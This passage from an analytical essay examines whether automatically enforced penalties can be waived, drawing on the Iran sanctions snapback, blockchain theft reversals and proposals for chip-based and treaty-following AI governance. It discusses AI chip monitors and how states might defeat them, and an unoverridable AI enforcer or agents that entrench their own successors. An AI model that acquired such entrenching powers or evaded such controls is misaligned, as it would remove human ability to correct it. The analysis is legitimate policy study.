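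On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran, a right that would expire on 18 October. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had then suspended cooperation with the UN's nuclear inspectors. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. So renegotiation was still possible, but the European governments could set conditions for it. Iran reached an understanding with the inspectors on 9 September, but the three governments did not consider it sufficient.

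The Council voted on 19 September on whether to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. Nobody needed the veto, since neither proposal came close to the nine votes needed to pass. The veto had still shaped the negotiations, because everyone knew that France and the United Kingdom could block an extension even if they lost their majority.

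The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They included an arms embargo, restrictions on nuclear and missile technology, and asset freezes. The EU restored its own sanctions two days later. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the result, arguing that the European governments had not followed the agreement's procedures and had themselves broken its terms. On 18 October the three countries declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. In November the inspectors' governing board criticised Iran, which then ended the September understanding on inspections.

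Snapback worked as designed, since the states that wanted the penalty could prevent a waiver. It is less clear whether it had deterred Iran, which kept to the main limits for more than three years but was also benefiting from the agreement. Iran's violations began a year after the United States withdrew. By then, American sanctions had taken away much of the promised trade, so Iran had less to gain by complying and less to lose if the UN sanctions returned.

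The European governments lost little trade through enforcement, because most of their companies had already left Iran to avoid American penalties. They did lose influence over Iran and some of the remaining inspections. Russia and China stood to lose arms sales and other business if they applied the sanctions. They could not stop the old resolutions from returning, but each state has to enforce an embargo at its own borders, and Russia and China, the two most likely suppliers of weapons to Iran, said that this embargo did not bind them.

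## Observed cases: contracts run by software

The United Nations sanctions on Iran returned without a vote, but each state still had to enforce them. A smart contract, a program that pays out money under conditions set in its code, can enforce itself if the assets it governs are recorded on the same blockchain. Many computers keep copies of the blockchain and run the same program, so nobody can stop a payment by switching off one machine. Depending on the network, the operators of these computers are miners, who compete with computing power to add entries, or validators, who put up tokens as a stake. Holden and Malani write that undoing a recorded transaction takes a majority of the network's computing power or tokens.

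Such majorities have formed several times since 2016, mostly to undo thefts. These cases show how hard it is to override a contract that no single party can stop, although none of them involved cancelling a penalty.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, received tokens in return, and could leave by splitting off their share into a new fund. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in this procedure. The program sent out money before it recorded the payment, so the attacker could request the same payment repeatedly. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith, puts the loss at about 3.6 million ether, which was a third of the fund's capital and worth $50 million to $60 million at the time.

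The fund's rules prevented the attacker from spending the money until 27 July (Cryptonewz, 2016), so Ethereum's users had almost six weeks to respond.

Users disagreed about whether to respond at all, because the program had done what its code allowed and some thought that a contract on a blockchain should mean exactly what its code does. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, described a community divided over how to fix the problem and whether there was anything to fix. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used similar tricks to try to move money to safety and partly succeeded, according to Fortune (2016).

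The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that splits the blockchain in two unless everybody adopts it. The new software would move the fund's ether, including the ether held by the attacker, to a contract from which investors could withdraw 1 ether for every 100 tokens. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision. Ether holders therefore voted, in proportion to their holdings, on whether a widely used Ethereum program would adopt the fork by default. In the last count given in Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*, 87 percent were in favour. The vote was not binding, since operators could still choose either setting.

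The fork took place on 20 July, a week before the deadline. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 percent of miners followed it. The rest could keep running the old blockchain, on which the attacker still owned the stolen ether. The old blockchain survives as Ethereum Classic. But *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) announced that the Ethereum Foundation was putting its resources behind the new one, and the old one has never had a comparable following.

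In a fork, unlike a treaty vote, the losing side can keep the outcome it prefers, but it loses the other users, whose demand gives the tokens most of their value. A fork also risks a split that would hurt the majority, which is a reason to fork rarely.

### Later overrides

On 22 May 2025, an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* reports that validators froze $162 million of it before the attacker could move it elsewhere. They then voted on whether to take the frozen money back. Under the rules in Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident*, more than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and more stake had to vote yes than no. The foundation left its own stake out of the count. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed early.

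The resulting upgrade let a specified address act as the attacker's two accounts, for one transaction each. The money went to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the foundation and an auditing firm each held two of the keys.

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, needed far fewer people, because nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can change its core software immediately. On 21 April 2026 the council seized 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, the proceeds of a theft from a service called Kelp DAO three days earlier. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council added a function that could impersonate the holder of any account, used it to move the ether, and restored the original software, in a single step.

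Most users who replied to the announcement approved, but several asked what would stop the council from using the same power in a less clear case. The council used it again within seven months. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, reports that nine members approved a second seizure, of about $30 million linked to a theft from the exchange Binance.

The validators of Cronos took a cruder approach. On 30 August 2026, an attacker inflated the price of a little-traded token and used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million. The validators halted the network and deleted the last hour and 54 minutes of its history, including every unrelated transaction from that time. This recovered about $111.2 million, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). The other $9.2 million had already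 moved to other networks, which the Cronos validators did not control.

Contracts on all these networks executed automatically, but whether the results were final depended on the people who ran each network. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist reversal because thousands of independent operators would have to coordinate, not because reversal is mathematically impossible. The DAO fork fits this explanation because it took weeks of public argument, while Arbitrum's council needed nine signatures.

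Public opinion can also restrain a small group. In December 2025 the operators of the Flow blockchain planned to delete part of its history after a theft, but dropped the plan after a backlash. Their replacement plan left the history alone but still gave one account temporary powers that do not normally exist (Cryptonewz, 2025). Such interventions are spreading despite this opposition. Polygon's developers aim to recover tokens from five blocked addresses through a hard fork on 10 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout*, 2026).

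Speed mattered in every case. The DAO's waiting period left time to rescue its investors' money, while about $61 million left Sui before the freeze. This supports the point from contract theory that a penalty is safest from renegotiation when it takes effect before anyone can discuss it.

### Contracts that their owners can change

If a contract has an owner who can change it, there is no need to change the whole network. Nobody can edit a contract's code once it is on Ethereum, but programmers have found ways around this. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) describes the best-known method. Users deal with a proxy, a contract that holds the data and forwards each request to a second contract containing the rules. The owner can change the rules by pointing the proxy to a different second contract. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) explains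 that the address stays the same, so users may not notice the change.

Developers usually make smart contracts upgradable for innocent reasons. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024), which distinguishes six common upgrade methods, points out that owners otherwise cannot repair a faulty contract or add features. But anyone who can repair a penalty clause can also remove it. If changes require both parties' signatures, the parties can agree to cancel the penalty after an offence, as they could with a paper contract.

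Some contracts instead give this power to anyone who holds enough voting tokens, which an attacker can buy. In 2026 somebody spent $20,200 on tokens of Neutron, a network in decline, and won a vote to take over applications that held $9.5 million. Neutron and a connected network, Cosmos Hub, had to pause, and the attacker took $1.8 million, according to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. An offender could buy a waiver of a penalty in the same way if the votes cost less than the penalty.

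Many owners limit their own power with a time lock, which delays each approved change for a fixed period. Users can then inspect the change and withdraw their money if they dislike it. The trading service Drift had no such delay in April 2026, when attackers tricked members of its security council into approving transactions in advance. Travers Smith reports that the attackers took about $285 million in twelve minutes.

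Ordinary changes to Arbitrum's basic rules take much longer than the council's emergency actions. Arbitrum's *ArbOS 61 Elara* gives a total of more than 30 days. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* lists a three-day wait followed by a vote of 14 to 16 days. Particle.news' *Arbitrum Backs $71 Million ETH Release as Aave Completes rsETH Liquidations* mentions a further delay of about eight days before money can move.

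A lock of this kind protects a penalty only if the penalty is carried out before a waiver can take effect. A waiver that takes 30 days comes too late to save a deposit that the contract destroys within a week of an offence, but it can lift a ten-year ban after the first month. Delaying the penalty itself weakens it, because everybody then has time to prevent it, as the DAO's attacker found. A lock also doesn't help if a council can bypass it in an emergency, because the parties may treat an unwelcome penalty as an emergency.

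### Can code prevent renegotiation?

Holden and Malani suggested having a smart contract collect the damages for a breach. They also suggested a way to avoid paying a third party, who might sell a release or share the money with the offender. The program would send the penalty to randomly generated accounts and then publish the keys to those accounts, so that anyone on the network could take the money. They compare this to announcing that a pile of cash is lying on a street corner in Manhattan. The parties could not negotiate a way out because they would have nobody to bargain with before the payment and the money would be gone afterwards.

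The parties might leave the penalty in place but undo its effect with a second contract on more generous terms. Holden and Malani would therefore let the program monitor the parties' accounts and messages and impose a further penalty if it detected such a deal. They admit that the program could not overhear face-to-face conversations, and that a crude rule against second deals would also block honest ones.

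Most of the overrides reversed thefts, which differs from waiving an agreed penalty, so they are weak evidence against the proposal. A theft has a victim who never agreed to the loss, and the thief opposes the reversal. The reversal on Sui went ahead without the attacker's signature. With a waiver, both parties want the change, but they need help from operators who have no stake in the contract. Those operators had reason to reverse the large thefts, which affected many users and threatened confidence in the whole network. They would gain nothing by rescuing one firm from a penalty it had accepted, and each override would give users less reason to trust other contracts.

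Holden and Malani's argument is therefore plausible for an ordinary commercial penalty on a large network, if the contract has no owner who can change it. It is much weaker if the penalty is large enough to affect the network, or if a small council can intervene. It fails if the parties run the network themselves. Two governments that together controlled all the validators could cancel a penalty without persuading anyone else, just as the participants in some proposed schemes for AI chips could sign new rules.

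Their claim that a court could not reverse a transaction, because it would not control a majority of the network, has also turned out to be too broad. After Arbitrum's council seized the ether from the Kelp theft, holders of Arbitrum's tokens voted in a non-binding poll to release it to a recovery effort, as Particle.news reported. But people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea claimed the ether, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*. Their lawyer served a restraining notice on the token holders by posting it on their online forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*).

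Aave LLC, one of the companies behind the recovery, challenged the notice in a New York federal court. On 8 May the court allowed a vote on moving the ether to Aave LLC, on condition that the restraint would then apply to that company. Token holders could vote without violating the notice, according to the revised proposal by Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*. The court could act without a majority of the network because it could give orders to people who had the power to move the ether. In 2023 an English court had similarly ordered the company behind an application called Oasis to recover stolen assets by exploiting a flaw in its own software.

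Both orders depended on someone still having control. If a contract had no owner and had already distributed the penalty among strangers, a court could still order one party to compensate the other. Holden and Malani anticipated this, and note that if a court awards the offender damages of D, the program could raise the penalty from 100 to 100 + D.

Holden and Malani's design has limited uses because the program can take only assets it can reach. The parties have to deposit the full penalty in advance or arrange a loan to cover it, so the program can't impose penalties such as a trade embargo or a renewed arms race. Holden and Malani also acknowledge that honest mistakes are a problem, since a program that makes no exceptions will penalize a party for a message sent by accident.

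Blockchains do impose one agreed penalty, known as slashing, on a large scale. Validators who break certain rules, for example by approving two conflicting versions of the record, can lose part of their stake. The validators who could cancel this penalty are also subject to it. Like the euro area's finance ministers, those who expect to make the same mistake have a reason to be lenient. But slashing also protects the value of the tokens they hold, so they could lose more by forgiving a colleague than governments would lose by waiving a fine they would have shared.

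## What proposed AI agreements say about revision

Proposals for machine-enforced AI agreements also leave somebody with the power to change the rules, but they differ on who that is.

The commitments that exist in December 2026 are much weaker than these proposals. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises made in September, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, commits its signatories to sharing alerts about serious incidents but sets no common limits on risk. Neither agreement imposes an automatic penalty on a signatory that breaks its commitments.

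The more detailed proposals rely on hardware, software or inspectors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips sealed in tamper-proof cases with a second processor that monitors their work. This processor can report how the chip is used or block computations that break agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie apply the design to agreements between states. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty.

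Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some leading models of August 2025 required. Inspectors would monitor all but the smallest clusters of AI chips.

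| | Who can change the rules | Response to a violation | Cost to the other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips that enforce rules** | All approving states, or a large majority | The chip refuses the work | Little, unless a state defeats the mechanism |
| **Chips that only report** | The participating states | The others stop complying | A dangerous race |
| **Treaty-following agents** | The parties to the treaty | The agent refuses; if it fails to, the others may stop complying | Loss of the treaty's benefits |
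| **Draft treaty on superintelligence** | The United States and China, jointly | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or military strikes | Lost trade and a risk of war |

### Whose consent a change needs

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers. Each chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them with its own cryptographic key. This stops one state from using the rules for its own political ends, but a new restriction has to satisfy even the approver most willing to take risks. Adding approvers also slows every change.

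The alternative is to let a large majority approve changes. The majority could single out one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only its companies use. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

The draft treaty lets far fewer parties decide. Its Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and an amendment takes effect as soon as they agree. Other parties can recommend amendments but have no vote. Scher and colleagues chose a small council so that the treaty could adapt quickly, and they argue that requiring consensus protects it from short-term pressure to relax the limits. Consensus does protect against pressure in one of the two countries, but if both governments want to relax the limits, they can do so even if every other party objects.

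Governments with treaty-following agents would negotiate an amendment clause, as they do for any treaty. If only some governments accepted an amendment, each agent would apply the version binding on its own state. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that such partial amendments could fragment the agreement but does not settle how to handle them.

These governments could also change what the treaty means without amending it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the standard rules of interpretation, requires interpreters to consider the parties' later agreements and how they have applied the treaty. An agent that follows these rules would have to do the same. If the parties jointly declared a lenient reading, or regularly overlooked a certain kind of breach, their agents might come to accept as lawful conduct that they would once have treated as a breach.

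A government might try to produce this effect alone by flooding the internet with false evidence of how states apply the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could guard against this by relying only on authenticated records. The parties could also appoint a tribunal to settle disputed meanings, but its rulings might drift so far from what the parties intended that some would leave the treaty.

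### Rules that expire

New rules have no effect on a chip whose owner never installs them, so Aarne and Petrie propose that each set of rules expire after a limited time, such as three months. A chip that has not received an update by then shuts down or, in a more advanced design, switches to basic rules that allow only small or pre-approved computations.

The deadline creates another problem, because any approver could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group, perhaps a majority of approvers, extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could publicly approve stricter ones while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed two of three approvers, any two could threaten the third with a shutdown.

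If one approver finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips, the others will want to lift the restrictions on theirs, but they need the offender's signature to do it. The offender can refuse, keeping its rivals bound while it gets ahead. It may also be able to block extensions so that their chips stop working. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make such agreements unacceptable to many important states. In the treaty models, a unanimity rule kept an offender's friends from cancelling its punishment. Here the rule keeps the other parties' restrictions in place, which protects the offender from retaliation.

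The draft treaty has a faster procedure for emergencies. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body can immediately change the limit on training runs, the size of chip cluster that inspectors monitor, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China can end the change by blocking approval.

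Aarne and Petrie also consider limiting what future rules may contain. Most such limits would be hard to express in code, but a ratchet that only lets the rules become more permissive is relatively simple. It could suit a world that had banned most large computations after a disaster and wanted to allow them again one type at a time. This ratchet would protect chip owners from new burdens, but protecting a penalty from being weakened would require a ratchet that only lets the rules become stricter.

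### What happens to a violator

A chip that blocks a banned computation prevents the violation, so the parties have no penalty to cancel. The same is true of an agent that refuses an illegal instruction.

Tampering with a chip does carry an automatic penalty. If somebody breaks into the case, the chip erases the secret keys it uses to prove what it has been doing. It could also disable itself permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the updatable processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The chip's owner bears the loss before anybody can negotiate, but the loss is limited to the value of the chip, which is trivial compared with what a government might hope to gain from winning an AI race.

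Larger violations still require governments to respond. Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two blocs, worth 1 to each. If one bloc defects and the other detects it, both start racing. In their main example, winning the race is worth 1.5, losing it is worth 0, and there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that defected first wins with probability p. The expected payoffs are

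1.5 × 0.9 × p for the defector and 1.5 × 0.9 × (1 − p) for the other bloc.

A bloc expects to do worse by defecting than by complying if p is below about 0.74. With p = 0.6, for example, the defector expects 0.81 and the other bloc 0.54. Both figures are below 1, so both blocs would rather restore the agreement on its original terms than race. If defecting first is an advantage, the same is true for every p at which the threat deters defection, because the defector must expect less than 1 and the other bloc expects even less.

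In Aarne and Petrie's model, much as in Gan's model of a pause, the blocs cannot stop the race once it has begun. They discuss recovery from a violation separately, and think it is possible if the violator has not gained too large a lead. Trust would be hard to rebuild, though, because finding one secret data centre raises the question of how many others there are. The violator could make up for this by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. This would work somewhat like penance, since the inspections would burden the violator and give the other side information. Aarne and Petrie present recovery as making an agreement more resilient, and do not discuss how the prospect of it might tempt a state to cheat.

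Governments could also punish a violator by switching off its chips. In one version, each chip needs a regularly renewed licence, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states should be enough to renew it. This would prevent a hostile majority from disabling a country's computers. But a single ally could also protect a violator, and a violator among those states could sign its own licence.

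In another version, each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power on its own and keep the penalty in place without anyone else's agreement. But Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use this power often. They see it mainly as leverage that a country falling behind could use to bargain for slower development or a share of the technology.

Under the draft treaty, a party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then demand extra monitoring, order the party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. However, the Council decides by consensus. Even the euro area's finance ministers excluded the accused country from the vote, but the draft makes no exception for an accused member. The United States or China could therefore block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own sites.

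The draft compensates by letting any party act alone. With credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, a party may sabotage the project, seize chips or, as a last resort, launch military strikes. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The attacker would still face losses and danger. But Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone. A government that agreed with them would rather attack than let the project continue, so its threat would not depend on a wish to punish.

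The attack must end once the coalition certifies that the project has stopped, the violator verifiably gives up or destroys the chips involved, or the attacker decides that the threat has abated. A government that cheats, gets caught and stops in time may therefore lose little beyond the hardware. The treaty prescribes no further punishment, so nobody has to waive any. The Council could add sanctions, but a violator with a seat on it could veto them.

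*Treaty-Following AI* leaves punishment largely to existing international practice. If an agent breached the treaty anyway, the other states might stop complying or impose sanctions, and the treaty could collapse. These consequences have to influence the officials who decide which agents to deploy, because the agent itself evaluates only whether an action is lawful. Those officials could also replace a treaty-following agent with one that follows the treaty less strictly. Agents could in principle make sure that their successors obeyed the treaty too, but they would need powers that most governments would refuse to give them and that a malfunctioning agent could abuse.

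A treaty could also require agents to carry out a penalty. But if the parties later agreed to cancel the penalty, agents that followed the usual rules of interpretation would have to take that agreement into account.

### Leaving the agreement

Under the draft treaty, a party can also withdraw, but it must give twelve months' notice and spend that time proving that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It has to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining parties may still attack. Scher and colleagues write that a departing state could negotiate separately with the others to avoid this, but they set no limits on what it could offer in return.

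They acknowledge that such barriers may fail, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Their commentary therefore mentions stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or move important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them if a party withdrew.

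If chips enforce the rules, a state cannot unilaterally remove the restrictions from its existing chips. It can leave the agreement only gradually, by making unrestricted chips, which gives the other states time to respond. If chips only report, a state can leave at once, but so can the others. Aarne and Petrie think the second arrangement would probably be more stable, because a state that left first would gain less of a lead.

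*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could make some promises "nearly irrevocable", such as a leading AI power's promise to share the technology's future benefits. It also treats the design of withdrawal clauses as an open question, though that design would largely determine how irrevocable such a promise was.

### An enforcer that nobody can overrule

An AI system that controlled weapons could in theory enforce an agreement forever. Rival states would usually do better to peacefully divide what they want than to fight over it, but each fears that the other will break its promises once it is strong enough. An enforcer that reliably followed fixed rules could remove that fear. States that trusted it might give up their own weapons, and would have reason to make the arrangement permanent so that no future rival could renegotiate it.

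This arrangement would prevent a state from changing the settlement by force, but its designers would still have to decide in advance what the enforcer should do if every party asked it to cancel a penalty. If the enforcer complied, a violator could still hope for a waiver. If it refused, its errors might become permanent, along with the distribution of power when the parties signed. Leaders who controlled the negotiations could use such a system to entrench themselves at their own citizens' expense.

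### Why the authors want people to keep control

The detailed proposals all let people revise the rules, partly to allow for mistakes in the first version. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first chip rules might last only a month, so that engineers can fix errors quickly. Scher and colleagues describe many of the numbers in their treaty as guesses.

New information may also make good rules obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if training a model took 10²⁴ calculations in 2025, training an equally capable one in 2027 would take about a ninth as many. Scher and colleagues propose to ban much of the research behind this trend, but think the limit might still have to be lowered. They also want governments to be able to lift the restrictions once researchers know how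 to build superintelligence safely.

Another reason to allow revision is legitimacy, since states are more likely to accept rules that they had a say in and can change. *Treaty-Following AI* favours a human tribunal partly because it would tie the agents' interpretations to a legitimate human authority and avoid binding everyone to a text written at one moment in history.

Nearly all of these reasons support amendments, but only the risk of error clearly supports waivers as well. A government that loses its chips because of a faulty sensor should be able to get them back, but an appeals body could order their return without having the power to forgive real violations.

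None of the proposals separates these two powers or treats a waiver by mutual consent as a danger to the agreement. They focus more on the risk that a state will leave, block a necessary change or use the rules against a rival. This emphasis is understandable, since governments that distrust each other enough to need tamper-proof chips seem unlikely to be too forgiving. But distrust doesn't rule out mutual waivers. Democrats and Republicans distrust each other too, and they have repeatedly cancelled budget cuts that would have hurt them both.

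## A worked race agreement: which revision rights undo deterrence

A small model can show whether a party to a race agreement gains by cheating, first when the parties are allowed to waive the penalties and then when they are allowed only to amend the rules. The model is an illustration built from the theory, not a published result.

Two governments agree to stop developing more capable AI. If one of them violates the agreement, it gains G. A machine then begins to impose a penalty that lowers the violator's payoff by P and the other government's by K, where K is negative if the other government benefits from the penalty. The two governments can cancel the penalty if both agree. As in the opening example, G = 4, P = 10 and K = 4. We assume for now that the machine detects every violation.

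### The price of a waiver

If the governments cannot pay each other, both prefer to cancel the penalty. The violator keeps its 4 and loses nothing.

With side payments, the other government can charge for its consent. Cancelling the penalty saves the two of them P + K = 14. If the violator pays T, the other government gains K + T from the deal. Let s be that government's share of the total saving. Then K + T = s(P + K), so

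T = sP − (1 − s)K.

With equal shares, T = 5 − 2 = 3. The violator gained 4 and pays 3, so it still has a net gain of 1. The payment is low because the other government would also suffer if the talks failed.

A tougher bargainer could charge more. The other government needs at least (G + K)/(P + K) = 8/14, or about 57 percent, of the combined savings from cancelling the penalty to deter the violation. A larger penalty can also help. Doubling both costs, to 20 and 8, doubles the payment to 6. Without side payments, a larger penalty would make no difference, because the governments would cancel it too.

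Even with side payments, a larger penalty strengthens deterrence only if it hurts the violator sufficiently more than it hurts the other government. If it hurts both equally and they bargain as equals, the violator pays nothing to end it, however large the penalty is. If it hurts the other government more, that government pays the violator to end it.

Governments with equal bargaining power settle on a waiver payment of T = (P − K)/2. With P = 10, a transfer penalty has K = −10, so T = 10 and the violator pays as much for the waiver as it would lose to the penalty. Any penalty that costs the other government 2 or less (K ≤ 2) deters the violation, provided that the governments bargain over the waiver and do not simply forgive.

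### Speed, luck and a third signature

A machine may carry out part of the penalty before anyone can agree to stop it. If that part is a fraction f, the violator loses 10f and then pays 3(1 − f) to escape the rest. The violation no longer pays if

10f + 3(1 − f) ≥ 4, or f ≥ 1/7.

Chance can have the same effect. Suppose the governments manage to agree on a waiver only with probability q, perhaps because one of them has a hostile parliament. The condition is then

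3q + 10(1 − q) ≥ 4, or q ≤ 6/7.

Both conditions are stricter if the governments forgive without payment. The machine must then carry out at least two fifths of the penalty, or the chance of a waiver must be at most 60 percent, as in the opening example.

A fast penalty is the more dependable obstacle to a waiver. If both governments want a waiver after a violation, they will try to remove whatever stands in its way, so q may rise. But they cannot undo the part of the penalty that has already been carried out.

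The governments could also give a third party a veto over revisions. If the third party always refuses to allow one, the violator loses the full 10. If it takes bribes, the result depends on how much it charges. Suppose the three divide the saving of 14 equally, so that each gains 4.67. The violator then pays 5.33 in total, with 4.67 going to the third party and 0.67 to the other government. That is more than the violator gains from the violation, so even a corrupt third party can preserve deterrence if it demands a large enough bribe.

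A third party adds almost no deterrence if it sells its consent for a small payment, and none if it secretly returns that payment to the violator. Deterrence is also weak if the penalty harms the third party itself. If the third party would lose more than 4 from the penalty, the three-way bargain leaves the violator with a loss below 4. Countries that buy AI services from the violator might be in this position.

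The table gives the violator's total loss under each arrangement. A violation pays whenever the loss is below 4.

| | No side payments | Side payments, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiver always possible** | 0 | 3 |
| **One seventh of the penalty comes first** | 1.4 | 4 |
| **Two fifths of the penalty come first** | 4 | 5.8 |
| **Third party sells its consent** | – | 5.3 |
| **Third party always refuses** | 10 | 10 |
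| **Transfer penalty** | 10 | 10 |

### Amending the rules without forgiving

Now suppose the governments may change any rule for the future but cannot cancel or shorten a penalty already incurred. If the penalty takes effect immediately, the violator loses 10 and the other government loses 4, and no later decision can recover either loss.

The other government could still compensate the violator, either by agreeing to a rule that favours the violator next year or by paying it outside the agreement, but it has no reason to. A waiver would have spared the other government a loss of 4, whereas compensation would cost it money without sparing it any loss. The violator therefore still loses 10, and an unlimited right to amend does not undo deterrence.

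The violator might threaten to leave the agreement unless it is compensated. Whether this works depends on how much it would lose by leaving. In Gan's payoffs, restarting the race would reduce the violator's own payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, so the other country could ignore the threat.

Amendments are more dangerous when the penalty lasts for months or years, because a new rule can then have the same effect as a waiver. If the penalty is that both governments resume racing, a new pause starting tomorrow would end it, even though the pause concerns only future conduct. If the violator instead loses the use of a third of its chips for two years, the governments could leave that penalty in force but raise the violator's chip limit by the same amount.

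The agreement therefore needs a rule that either delays amendments relieving a current violator or forbids them until the penalty ends. For example, suppose the penalty lasts ten months, and each month the violator loses 1 and the other government loses 0.4. If a relieving amendment takes effect only after n months, the first n/10 of the penalty cannot be cancelled. Under the earlier conditions, a delay of about six weeks is enough if the governments would demand something in return for relief, and four months is enough if they would grant it for nothing. Amendments that do not affect a current penalty could still take effect at once.

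The delay must also apply to any amendment that would shorten it.

### Which race penalties both sides would cancel

The answer so far depends mostly on K, so the next question is how a real race penalty would affect the government that did not cheat.

| Penalty | Effect on the other government | Kind | Would both agree to cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both resume racing** | Loses as much as the violator, or more | Value-destroying | Yes |
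| **Both lose their data centres** | Usually loses heavily | Value-destroying | Yes, if they have time |
| **Only the violator's chips stop working** | Gains relative strength | Partly a transfer | Only for a high price |
| **The violator hands over chips** | Gains the chips | Transfer | No |
| **The violator pauses while the other catches up** | Gains ground | Partly a transfer | Only for a high price |

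Resuming the race is the most common threat in the published models and the worst one by this measure. In Gan's payoffs, each country's payoff is 1.5 lower if the race resumes than if the pause is restored. Since P = K, countries with equal bargaining power agree to return to the pause without any payment.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a violator can end up better off than if it had complied, even when the other bloc catches it. In the example from the previous section, the violator expects 0.81 from racing and the other bloc expects 0.54, so restoring an agreement worth 1 to each would gain the violator 0.19 and the victim 0.46. If they split the total gain equally, the victim transfers 0.135 to the violator, which ends up with 1.135 instead of the 1 it would have had by complying. The violator can demand this transfer because its head start leaves it with less to lose from racing. The calculation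 assumes that the restored agreement would be worth as much as the original.

In Gan's model, even a chance of forgiveness would shorten a pause. Each country pays for monitoring and initially has 12 months to respond to a violation. That time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep acquiring computing power, which could let a secret programme catch up faster. Deterrence then requires more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the pause. Gan finds that the agreement can last until month 18.9.

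This result assumes that a detected violation always leads to a race. Suppose instead that, with some probability, the two countries return to the pause at its full value. The next table uses Gan's other inputs, but every row after the first is a new calculation.

| Chance of returning to the pause | Detection needed to deter | Response time needed | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 32% | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
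| **25%** | 38% | 8.7 months | Just before month 12 |
| **50%** | 48% | 11.9 months | Within the first month |
| **100%** | 100% | No finite time | Never starts |

With a one-in-four chance of forgiveness, the agreement loses about seven months. If the chance is one in two, the countries would have little reason to sign. The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, so the size of the drop is more informative than the dates.

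The threat to resume racing can also fail the older test of credibility. In the scenario behind the model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a higher risk than in Gan's main example. At that risk, the leading country would rather keep waiting than race, so it would not carry out the threat even if nobody asked it to relent. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

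### Destroying or disabling chips

Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, replaces the threat of a race with a threat to destroy data centres. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. If one country broke the agreement, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and expect to lose its own in return.

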